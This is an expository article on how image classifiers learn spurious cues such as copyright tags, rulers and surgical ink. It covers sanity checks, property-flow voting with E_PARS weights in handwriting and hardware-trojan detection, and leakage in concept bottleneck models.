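# Sanity checks and property decomposition for debugging and certifying learned classifiers

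## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier for skin images might output "benign" or "malignant". Developers rarely write the classifier's rules by hand. Instead, they collect examples, label each with its correct class, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. The resulting rule can consist of millions of numbers, and developers learn very little from reading them about which parts of an image affect the output.

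A classifier can score well while relying on something that has nothing to do with its task, so developers need ways to detect this, such as sanity checks and property decomposition. A *sanity check* is a quick test that a sound classifier, or a sound method of explaining one, must pass. A failure reveals a fault, but a classifier or method that passes may still be unsound. A *property* is an attribute of an input that a person can name and that may bear on its class, such as a closed loop in a digit or a ragged border on a skin lesion. Property decomposition expresses a classifier's decision as contributions from separate properties.

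### What a test score measures

In mathematical terms a classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function L measures how far the output for an example lies from its label. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small over n labelled examples:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Training usually takes a few examples at a time, computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many steps, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The loss depends only on the output and the label, not on how the classifier got from the image to the output. If two image features predict the label equally well, the loss does not favor the one a doctor would use.

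A classifier could also reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so developers hold back some of the labelled data and measure accuracy on it after training. This detects memorising well, but the held-back images normally come from the same clinics and cameras as the training images, and a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts, including accidental ones. A common assumption in machine learning is that training and test data share one distribution, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) point out in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a study of melanoma classifiers, that this usually fails in real use.

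A *spurious property* is a property that predicts the class in the available data but has no valid connection with it. One example is the presence of a ruler, which dermatologists sometimes lay beside a lesion to show its scale. Suppose they do so mostly when a lesion worries them, so that in a collection of 500 malignant and 500 benign images, a ruler appears in 90% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. Suppose also that a classifier ignores the skin and outputs "malignant" whenever there is a ruler.

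| Group | Images | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 450 | malignant | 450 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 50 | benign | 0 |
| Benign, with ruler | 50 | malignant | 0 |
| Benign, no ruler | 450 | benign | 450 |

A classifier that labels an image malignant whenever it shows a ruler gets 900 of the 1,000 images (90%) right, and it will get about 90% on any held-out sample from the same collection. If p is the share of malignant images with a ruler, q is the share of benign images with one, and the classes are the same size, accuracy is ½p + ½(1 − q), or ½ + (p − q)/2. At a clinic where rulers appear equally often in both classes, however common they are, p equals q and accuracy falls to 50%, the level of chance.

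The test can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier that uses only the lesion might be right 85% of the time at either clinic. The ruler classifier would still score five points higher on the held-out images, so a developer who chooses by score would discard the better classifier.

The evidence against the ruler classifier is in the test set, in the two middle rows of the table. The classifier misses every melanoma without a ruler, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) is zero. But to find this, someone has to think of rulers and sort the images by them. If every malignant image had a ruler and no benign one did, those two rows would be empty, and sorting would not reveal the problem.

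### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known real case concerns horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled for twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.60 and the older classifier 80.45, where 100 would mean ranking every true horse image above the rest. Averaged over all twenty classes, the older classifier trailed by twelve points, which makes its horse score look odd in hindsight.

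Lapuschkin and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that splits a classifier's output into one number per pixel, with the numbers adding up to the output. A heatmap of these numbers shows which parts of the image contributed most. The horse and its rider contributed most to the network's output, while a copyright tag in the lower left corner contributed most to the Fisher vector classifier's. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and test images, and the research community had overlooked it for almost a decade.

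Editing the pictures confirmed the explanation that the heatmap suggested. Erasing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from detecting a horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier output "horse".

The classifier used other cues besides the tag. Only a fifth of the horse images had tags, so it could hardly have scored 80 by detecting them alone. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four recurring strategies for recognising horses: looking for the horse and rider, the hurdles of a show-jumping course, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The same grouping revealed a fault in the neural network that nobody had spotted by looking through heatmaps one at a time. To recognise aeroplanes, the network partly relied on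 the plain blue padding that the developers' own software had added to make the pictures square.

Psychologists call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### Medical images

Medical image datasets also contain accidental correlations that a classifier can learn in place of signs of disease, often because the image records what a doctor has already done. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays in popular datasets were taken after treatment and show a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis but have no drain yet. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025)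 describes earlier pneumonia classifiers that had learned to identify the hospital system a scan came from, since pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. It also describes plasters in skin images, which occur mostly beside benign lesions, so a classifier that relies on them may label a melanoma as benign.

Rulers can also mislead commercial classifiers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a melanoma classifier that was already on the market and had been trained on more than 150,000 images. They gave it pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, both without a scale bar and with digitally added bars from six manufacturers, one design at a time. Specificity, the share of benign moles the classifier correctly passed, was 87.9% without a bar and fell to between 0% and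 43.9% with four of the six designs. At 0%, the classifier classified every benign mole as a melanoma. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, did not change significantly.

An earlier study by the same group, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested the effect of surgical ink by photographing 130 lesions before and after marking the skin with gentian violet. With the ink, the classifier's specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58 among the 107 benign moles. Cropping the ink out of the pictures reduced false alarms to 3. The effect is hard to dispute because the lesions were the same throughout. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common on melanomas in the training images, but that explanation remains a conjecture.

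A more recent chest X-ray experiment shows the same arithmetic as the ruler table, but with real data. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) imitated the first months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce, by merging 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none showing COVID-19, with 535 images from a public COVID-19 collection. They then trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network already trained on medical images. Test accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier was right on every older image but reached only 75.2% on the newer collection, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The researchers used an explanation method to trace the problem to PubMedCLIP, which treated two X-rays as alike when both had text printed on them.

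Larger and newer models have this problem too. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested four pretrained chest X-ray models, two of them foundation models (large general-purpose networks that others adapt to particular tasks). They took X-rays whose reports noted no abnormality and used an image generator to add a single finding, such as fluid in the lungs, while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. A model that recognised each disease by its own signs should have raised its estimate for the added finding and little else. All four also raised their estimates for other findings, including ones with no medical link to the added one. Even in the least affected model, an added lung mass raised the estimates for every other finding, with percentile increases of 20 to 58%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models partly detect sickness in general.

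That reading is probably broadly right, but the generator's unintended changes make the evidence less clear. When prompted to add other conditions, it often enlarged the heart too, in 35 to 50% of images for most conditions, so some of the rise in heart findings was correct. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the generator had added, possibly because they reacted to a trace of the editing that people cannot see. Unrelated findings, such as a hernia score that rises after the generator adds lung fluid, are better evidence.

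A model that takes both text and images can answer questions about an image correctly from the text alone. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.89 on picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.56 with the pictures removed. Some of that second score is legitimate, since a patient's history does narrow down the diagnosis. A result in *MIRAGE* (2026) is harder to excuse. A small text-only model, trained on questions and answers without the images, beat human radiologists and every leading image-reading model in the comparison on a held-out chest radiology benchmark. A high score on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

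### Checking a property directly

Finding a spurious property in the data does not show that a classifier relies on it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a network may even carry information about the hospital or scanner internally without using it for the diagnosis. To test for reliance, the review recommends changing the suspect cue while keeping the clinical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

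In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component in an image network that concentrated on text in the corner of 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched that component off in a diagnostic version of the network, 10 of the 200 diagnoses changed, and images with the corner-reading behaviour were no more affected than the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same information. The corner text may equally matter little to the diagnosis, and their results do not settle which explanation is correct. The component already behaved this way in a network trained only on general photographs, so it cannot have learned this from X-ray labels.

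A *property check* is a sanity check that tests whether a classifier uses a property it should use, or one it should not. For the ruler classifier, a developer could paste a ruler onto benign images that have none. A sound classifier's output should not change, but the ruler classifier would switch to "malignant" on every image. To test whether the classifier uses the lesion, the developer could cover it and leave the ruler, and the output should then change. Neither check requires data from a second clinic. A test score estimates how often the classifier is right on images like those in the test, and a property check gives some indication of whether it would still be right without a particular incidental feature of those images, such as the ruler.

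A sanity check tests one property at a time, and only in the form the developer tried. In the study by Winkler and colleagues, two of the six scale bars caused no significant loss of specificity. A developer who tested only one of those two would have wrongly concluded that scale bars don't affect the classifier.

Some sanity checks test the explanation method rather than the classifier. A heatmap can look convincing and still misrepresent the model, so researchers use *randomisation tests*, in which they scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the heatmap changes. If it doesn't, the method can't be relied on to explain the model, though the model itself may be good. In the horse case, the heatmap led researchers to suspect the tag, but the property check, which involved erasing and pasting the tag, did not depend on the heatmap being right.

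*Certification* is a decision by an authority or accredited body that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. Both skin classifiers that failed on ink and scale bars had approval for sale at the time. Winkler and colleagues advise leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a classifier unless its makers have taken specific countermeasures. This in effect narrows the stated use to images without the spurious property. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei doubt that this can work, because every dermatologist would have to change a habit that may help them do their job.

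## Building a classifier from separately trained properties

The checks on copyright tags and scale bars examined trained classifiers, and each required guessing which property to test. A developer can also build the properties in from the start, by training one small model to recognise a digit from its loops, another from the ends of its lines, and so on, then combining their outputs in a vote. Each decision then comes with a list of the properties that supported it, and the developer can look up how reliable each property has been.

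Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2024), in *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Explain Recognition Results*, describe a handwriting classifier of this kind. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and EMNIST, a larger collection that includes letters.

### From an image to a vote

The first step is to apply a *property transform*, a function that alters an image to bring out one property. The stroke transform thins the writing to a skeleton of narrow lines. Other transforms find circles, ellipses, straight lines, corners, crossings or endpoints, and one fills enclosed regions so that a closed loop becomes a solid patch. Some of the ten transforms overlap, such as "circle", "ellipse" and "ellipse-circle".

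The developer then trains a separate model on each set of transformed images. Whitten and colleagues used two common types, the support vector machine (SVM), which fits boundaries between classes, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. A transform together with its model is a *flow*. The training images need only class labels because the transform supplies the property, whereas networks that predict concepts need people to mark those concepts in the images. An eleventh flow has no transform. Its model learns from the original image and can use anything in it, so the researchers call the flow unexplainable.

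Each flow outputs one class, which counts as its vote. Votes have different weights, because a flow that detects loops may be good at recognising an 8 and useless for telling a 5 from a 7. The weight is the flow's *effectiveness* E(j, c), a measure of how well flow j recognises class c, which the system calculates from the flow's results on the training data. To decide on an image, the system adds up the weights behind each class:

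W(c) = Σ E(j, c), over the flows j that voted for c

It then divides by the total weight of all the votes to get a *confidence*, and the class with the highest confidence wins:

Conf(c) = W(c) / Σₖ W(k)

A second number describes how much of the winning weight came from flows with a named property. The designer gives each flow a score Xⱼ between 0 and 1. In the handwriting experiments the ten property flows have a score of 1 and the untransformed flow has a score of 0. The *explainability* of a decision is the weighted average of these scores:

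Ex(c) = Σ E(j, c) Xⱼ / Σ E(j, c), over the flows j that voted for c

The slides for *Explainable AI Architectures*, Whitten's doctoral thesis at Case Western Reserve University, work through the classification of a handwritten 4. The untransformed, stroke, endpoint, convex hull and corner flows voted for 4, with a combined weight of 4.337. The line flow voted for 9 with a weight of 0.496, and the remaining five flows voted for 0 with a combined weight of 0.151. Confidence in 4 was therefore 4.337 / 4.984, or 87.0%. The untransformed flow supplied 1.0 of the winning weight, so explainability was 3.337 / 4.337, or 76.9%.

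The system uses these numbers to write a sentence stating that confidence is high for a 4 because of the stroke, endpoint, convex hull and corner properties. It adds that when the system outputs a 4, it is wrong 1.9% of the time, most often because the digit is a 9. The 87% is a share of the voting weight, not the probability of being right.

### A flow that always outputs "1"

Everything in this design depends on how the system measures effectiveness. For a given class, each of a flow's results falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are images of the class that the flow recognised, and false negatives (FN) are those it missed. False positives (FP) are other images that it wrongly assigned to the class, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. Four standard measures follow:

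- precision P = TP / (TP + FP), the share of votes for the class that were right
- recall R = TP / (TP + FN), the share of images of the class that the flow found
- specificity S = TN / (TN + FP), the share of other images that it kept out of the class
- accuracy A = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Earlier versions of the system used recall as the weight. Whitten and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a flow called *skeleton fill*, which classified every MNIST digit as a 1. About 11.2% of the training digits are 1s, so its results for the classes "1" and "0" were as follows.

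| Measure | Class "1" | Class "0" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 11.2% | undefined, no votes |
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 11.2% | 90.1% |

A flow that votes "1" for every image provides no information about any of them, yet its recall for class "1" is 100%, because recall is calculated only from images of that class. If votes were weighted by recall, this flow would add a full vote for "1" to every decision. Accuracy is misleading for the other nine digits, which the flow never recognises. It is about 90% for each of them, because about 90% of images belong to some other class.

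Whitten and colleagues propose multiplying all four measures:

E_PARS = P × A × R × S

For skeleton fill and class "1", the product is 0.112 × 0.112 × 1 × 0 = 0, so the vote disappears. For the other nine classes, recall is zero or close to it, so the product is negligible there too.

The researchers dropped the flow and introduced the corner property. The table shows that this model had learned nothing about loops or strokes, but not whether the transform destroyed the digit or the training failed. A table like this is an easy sanity check that a developer can run on every flow before combining them.

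### How the weights turned an "S" into a "1"

Skeleton fill is an extreme case that anyone would remove. Weaker versions of the same fault remain in flows that are useful for some classes. For example, eleven SVM flows voted on a handwritten capital S from the EMNIST test set, and Whitten and colleagues weighted those votes in three ways.

| Flow | Vote | Weight by recall | Weight by accuracy | Weight by E_PARS |
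|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | S | 0.923 | 0.996 | 0.834 |
| Corner | S | 0.509 | 0.979 | 0.251 |
| Line | S | 0.495 | 0.979 | 0.240 |
| Endpoint | S | 0.496 | 0.978 | 0.227 |
| Untransformed image | S | 0.924 | 0.996 | 0.839 |
| Enclosed region | 1 | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.004 |
| Circle | 1 | 0.995 | 0.842 | 0.083 |
| Ellipse-circle | 1 | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.085 |
| Crossing | 1 | 0.985 | 0.735 | 0.039 |
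| Convex hull | E | 0.260 | 0.977 | 0.107 |
| Ellipse | n | 0.108 | 0.977 | 0.041 |
| **Confidence in "S"** | | 43.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% |
| **Confidence in "1"** | | 51.7% | 28.8% | 7.7% |

With recall as the weight, the system outputs "1". The explanation attributes this output to the enclosed region, circle, ellipse-circle and crossing properties. That should make a reader suspicious, because a handwritten 1 normally has no loops or crossings.

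The fault is in the enclosed-region flow, which outputs "1" for 66% of all images, although only about 2.1% are 1s. Only 3% of those votes are right, while the stroke flow's votes for "S" are right 91% of the time. The enclosed-region model has probably learned to output "1" when a letter has no loop, because the flooding transform then has nothing to show. If so, the flow is reacting to the absence of a loop, and an S has no loop either. The composed sentence doesn't show this because it names the property without stating whether it was present.

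Weighting votes by accuracy gives the right answer here, but for a poor reason. Because each class is rare, a flow that seldom votes for a class is close to 98% accurate on it, whatever the flow's quality. The ellipse flow finds only 11% of the letters labelled "n", yet its vote for "n" has a weight of 0.977, more than any of the votes for "1". The weights are so similar that the result is close to a simple count, in which "S" had five votes to four.

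E_PARS removes almost all the weight from the flows that output "1" indiscriminately. Without the untransformed flow, "S" would still have 81% of the remaining weight, so the result does not depend on that flow.

The explainability score did not reveal the error in this example. With recall weighting, the wrong answer "1" had an explainability of 100%, because only property flows had voted for it, while the right answer "S" had 72.4%. With E_PARS, explainability for "S" fell to 64.9%, because the untransformed flow is one of the best and now counted for more. A high score means that named properties supplied the votes, but those votes can still be worthless.

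Overlapping properties cause another problem, which better weights only partly solve. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, derive conditions under which several kinds of vote, including a weighted majority, make the fewest errors. They assume, among other things, that the classifiers' outputs are independent within each class. The circle and ellipse-circle flows probably don't meet this assumption, because their transforms detect much the same shapes and their error counts are nearly identical. Under recall weighting, removing the ellipse-circle flow alone would have made "S" win by 3.35 to 2.98. But the stroke flow and the untransformed flow probably overlap too, and removing one of those as well would make "1" win again. The outcome therefore depends partly on how many near-duplicates the designer happened to include on each side.

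### The price in accuracy

Whitten and colleagues repeated the comparison on whole datasets, using each of fourteen measures as the weight. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly for four of these measures. In each cell, the first number is for the ten property flows and the second is for the same flows plus the untransformed one.

| Dataset and model | Weight by E_PARS | Weight by precision | Weight by accuracy | Weight by recall |
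|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 95.5 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 97.0 | 85.6 / 92.6 | 52.4 / 68.0 |
| MNIST, SVM | 95.4 / 97.3 | 94.2 / 96.7 | 92.0 / 95.1 | 85.1 / 91.7 |
| EMNIST, MLP | 71.7 / 77.4 | 70.4 / 76.8 | 47.7 / 60.0 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| EMNIST, SVM | 75.9 / 81.0 | 74.7 / 80.8 | 68.0 / 76.3 | 50.5 / 63.7 |

The letter S was evidently not an isolated case. On EMNIST, ten neural-network flows with votes weighted by recall were right 2.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing among 47 classes. With sensible weights, the same trained models reached 71.7%.

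Most of the improvement comes from penalising false positives, and the exact formula matters less. Precision alone stays within 1.3 percentage points of E_PARS throughout, and leaving accuracy out of the product lowers performance by at most 0.3 points. Whitten and colleagues caution that E_PARS may do less well on larger datasets with more classes.

A classifier that uses only property flows scores about two points lower on MNIST, and five to six points lower on EMNIST, than one that also includes the untransformed flow. This comparison omits the untransformed model used alone, which the 2025 Case Western Reserve University slides include for MNIST. The slides also include two stronger types of model: a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is designed for images, and ResNet-50, a much deeper CNN.

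| Model type | Untransformed alone | Ten property flows | All eleven | Average explainability of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 98.3% | 96.2% | 97.9% | 67.2% |
| SVM | 97.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| CNN | 99.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 69.9% |

For every model type, the untransformed model was most accurate by itself, and adding ten property flows made it slightly worse. Because MNIST is easy, the differences are clearer in errors per 1,000 digits than in percentages. The CNN made 6 errors with the untransformed model alone, 27 with only the property flows, and 13 with all eleven combined. With ResNet-50, combining them had a negligible effect, raising errors from 11 to 12.

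A developer who wants both the accuracy and the votes could let the untransformed model decide alone and use the property flows only to flag images on which they disagree with it. The explanation would then describe the flows rather than the model that made the decision, so it could be wrong about the model's reasons. When the flows vote on the decision, the explanation describes at least part of how it was made.

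### A harder case in circuit design

Handwriting suits the method because an image contains many properties that a person can name and a program can extract. The same group also tried the method on hardware trojans, where neither was true. A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip's design, usually with a trigger that fires only under a very rare combination of inputs. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2024) starts from five measurements of each point in a circuit. One counts the inputs to the logic gates two levels upstream, and the other four give the distances to the nearest memory elements and to the chip's inputs and outputs.

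With no image to transform, they defined a property as any combination of these measurements, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 properties, and trained an SVM on each. They set the designer's score by a formula in which |Pⱼ| is the number of measurements in the combination:

Xⱼ = 1 − (|Pⱼ| − 1) / 4

A property that uses a single measurement therefore scores 1, and one that uses all five scores 0. In the first of three worked examples, the system correctly identified a trojan with 99.6% confidence, but explainability was only 41.1% because fourteen of the fifteen contributing properties combined three or more measurements. In the other two, it classified a trojan as harmless and a harmless point as a trojan. Three chosen examples do not establish an error rate. Still, Whitten and colleagues concluded that the explanations had "only marginal utility" and preferred a method that showed the engineer similar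 cases from the training data.

Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) ran a larger test in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*. They trained 31 models on the same combinations, this time with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The test set had 11,392 gates, of which 72 belonged to trojans. Weighted by E_PARS, the property models found 64 of the 72 but raised nearly 3,700 false alarms, so only 1.7% of the gates they flagged belonged to trojans. A single XGBoost model using all five measurements found 50 of the 72, with 54 false alarms.

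The researchers then weighted the votes of the same 31 models by their Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between predicted and true classes and is hard to inflate when one class is rare. They also raised the share of votes needed to flag a gate, choosing the threshold on separate validation data. The property models now raised only 7 false alarms but found just 25 trojans. Because both the weights and the threshold changed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the earlier failure was due to E_PARS. But the 31 models did contain usable information that the first voting method had failed to use.

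Whitten and colleagues also ranked the 31 models by E_PARS and by MCC, and no model was in the top five of both rankings. The highest E_PARS, 0.571, is hard to reconcile with the highest MCC, 0.418, if both refer to trojans. E_PARS is a product, so a value of 0.571 requires precision and recall of at least 0.571 each, and with trojans this rare, such a model would have an MCC of about 0.75. The E_PARS figures may refer to harmless gates or to an average over both classes, so the mismatch is weak evidence against E_PARS as a measure of trojan detection.

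A more serious weakness is that the measurements may not carry over to new circuits. The random split had put gates from every circuit into both the training and the test data. When the researchers held back one whole family of circuits at a time, the single XGBoost model's precision fell from 48% to 2.5% and its recall from 69% to 4.8%. They attribute the drop to the five measurements depending largely on a circuit's overall size and connectivity. An explanation such as "many inputs, close to an output" can therefore use terms an engineer recognises and still rely on a rule that fails on an unfamiliar design.

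### What else a property flow can use

A flow is named for the property its designer meant the transform to bring out, but the model learns from whatever is left in the transformed image. Suppose a developer of skin classifiers adds a flow for ragged borders and uses an edge detector as its transform. The edge detector also preserves the edges of any ruler in the picture, so a model trained on these pictures could learn to detect the ruler. Its votes would still appear in every explanation under the name "border".

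The stroke flow has a mild form of this problem. Its E_PARS on the letter S is 0.834, compared with 0.839 for the untransformed image, so thinning the writing removed almost nothing that the model needed. The thinned skeleton still contains the loops, crossings, corners and endpoints that other flows are supposed to handle separately. "An S because of its stroke" therefore means little more than "an S because of its shape", yet the stroke flow has the full explainability score of 1. If the designer had given it 0, the explainability of the S would have fallen from 64.9% to 30% without any change to the models or their votes.

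Removing every property but one from an image takes deliberate work. To make images that contain an object's texture but not its shape, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) takes patches from inside the object, away from any contour, and rearranges them to break up the remaining structure. People then inspect the results and discard failures. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which studies programs that label every pixel of an image, also trains a separate network for each cue and combines their outputs. To isolate colour, it leaves the image unchanged and restricts the network to one pixel at a time. This network cannot detect shape in any image, which is a stronger guarantee than a transform usually gives. The study also names its partly filtered images after all the cues left in them, for example "shape with color".

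If the network's structure does not provide such a guarantee, a developer can run property checks on the individual flow. For the border flow, the developer would erase the ruler from the original photograph, apply the transform again and check whether the vote changes. Whitten and colleagues did not run this kind of test in their handwriting experiments. They measured accuracy and worked through single images, but did not plant a spurious property in the data to see whether it would show up in the votes.

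The weights would not expose it, because effectiveness, like a test score, measures how well a flow predicts the class in the available data. In the invented collection of 1,000 skin images, a flow that detected only rulers would have precision, accuracy, recall and specificity of 90% each, so its E_PARS would be 0.9⁴, or 0.66. A flow that used only the lesion and was right 85% of the time in both classes would get 0.52. The ruler flow would also have an explainability score of 1, since anyone can name a ruler. Unlike with an ordinary classifier, though, the word "ruler" would appear in the explanation. A dermatologist could then object to it, and the developer could delete that flow without retraining the others.

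## Predicting named concepts before the class

A developer can ask people to mark properties in the training images, then train a network to predict those marks, instead of relying on image transforms to bring out the properties. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks and gave it the name most researchers now use.

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first stage, g, takes an image x and outputs a score for each *concept*, meaning a property as the network represents it internally, here as one dedicated output. The second stage, f, computes the class from those scores and receives nothing else:

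ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The hats mark predicted values, while c and y are the true concepts and class. Koh and colleagues tried the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also tried it on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

### Three ways to train the two stages

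Let L_C measure the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the class. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)
- sequential: g trains as before, and f then minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) with g held fixed
- joint: f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)]

In independent training, f learns from true concept values, so it works well when a person corrects the concept values. In normal use, though, it receives g's imperfect scores, which it never saw in training. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training also uses the class error to adjust g, which can raise accuracy but makes scores match their named concepts less closely. The hyperparameter λ sets how strongly concept errors count in joint training.

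| Training | Knee grade, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Bird species, wrong | Bird species with shuffled backgrounds, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the X-rays, the concepts cost nothing in accuracy. On the birds they cost between two and seven percentage points.

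The last column comes from a test of whether the models rely on a spurious property, the background. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in the training images and shuffling the backgrounds in the test images. The bottleneck models made fewer errors, probably because many species share each concept, so the concept appears against many backgrounds, but they still got almost half the birds wrong. Their concept error also rose from about 3% on the original photographs to about 7%, which suggests that the first stage had learned some of the background too, although pasted birds may simply be harder to recognise.

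### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the class depends only on the concept scores, a person can change one score and see what happens to the class. Suppose a skin classifier has three concepts, ragged border, uneven colour and asymmetry, and its second stage computes

s = 3ĉ₁ + 2ĉ₂ + 2ĉ₃ − 3.5

and turns s into a probability of malignancy, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). For one photograph the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Then s = 2.7 + 0.4 + 1.2 − 3.5 = 0.8, the probability is 69%, and the output is "malignant". A dermatologist looks at the lesion, sees a smooth border and sets the first score to 0. Now s = −1.9, the probability drops to 13%, and the output changes to "benign".

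This correction is a property check on the second stage. If the probability had stayed the same or risen, the classifier would not be using the border as a dermatologist would. The correction does not test the first stage, which may have mistaken a ruler's edge for a ragged border. The developer still has to edit the photograph to test that.

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, so its concept scores evidently did not represent the concepts they were named after. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a good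 rule for choosing which concepts to correct could cut class errors more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline, for the same number of corrections.

People correct fewer wrong concepts than a simulation does. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 people classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts in the sparrow task and 22% in the email task, where the concepts, such as "time pressure", were more subjective.

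Participants classified sparrows with 73% accuracy without help, 79% when shown only the model's answer, and 83% when shown concepts they could change. The last two figures don't differ significantly. Participants who changed at least one concept reached 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### When a score carries more than its name

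Suppose a second lesion has the same three scores, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and its border really is ragged, but the border score is 0.9 because a ruler lies beside the lesion. Without the ruler, it would be 0.6. Both values count as "ragged", so the concept is correct either way. But with 0.6, s falls to −0.1, the probability falls to 48%, and the output becomes "benign". The ruler changes the class, but the explanation lists a ragged border in both cases.

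This is called *leakage*, which means that a concept score carries information about the class that the concept itself does not. Confirming the concept might expose it. If the dermatologist agrees that the border is ragged and raises its score from 0.6 to 1, the probability jumps to 75% and the class changes, although she has only agreed with the model. Setting the border score to 0 would not expose the leakage, because the probability would fall as it should.

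In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed leakage in models trained on the knee X-rays. They trained each model with a single concept and compared it with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. A model that used only its concept should not do much better than this predictor, whose typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while the sequential and independent models stayed close to the predictor, which suggested that joint training caused the leakage.

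Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then also found leakage in sequential training. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help. A second stage trained on the two concept scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" varies with how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also indicates roughly what kind of digit the image shows.

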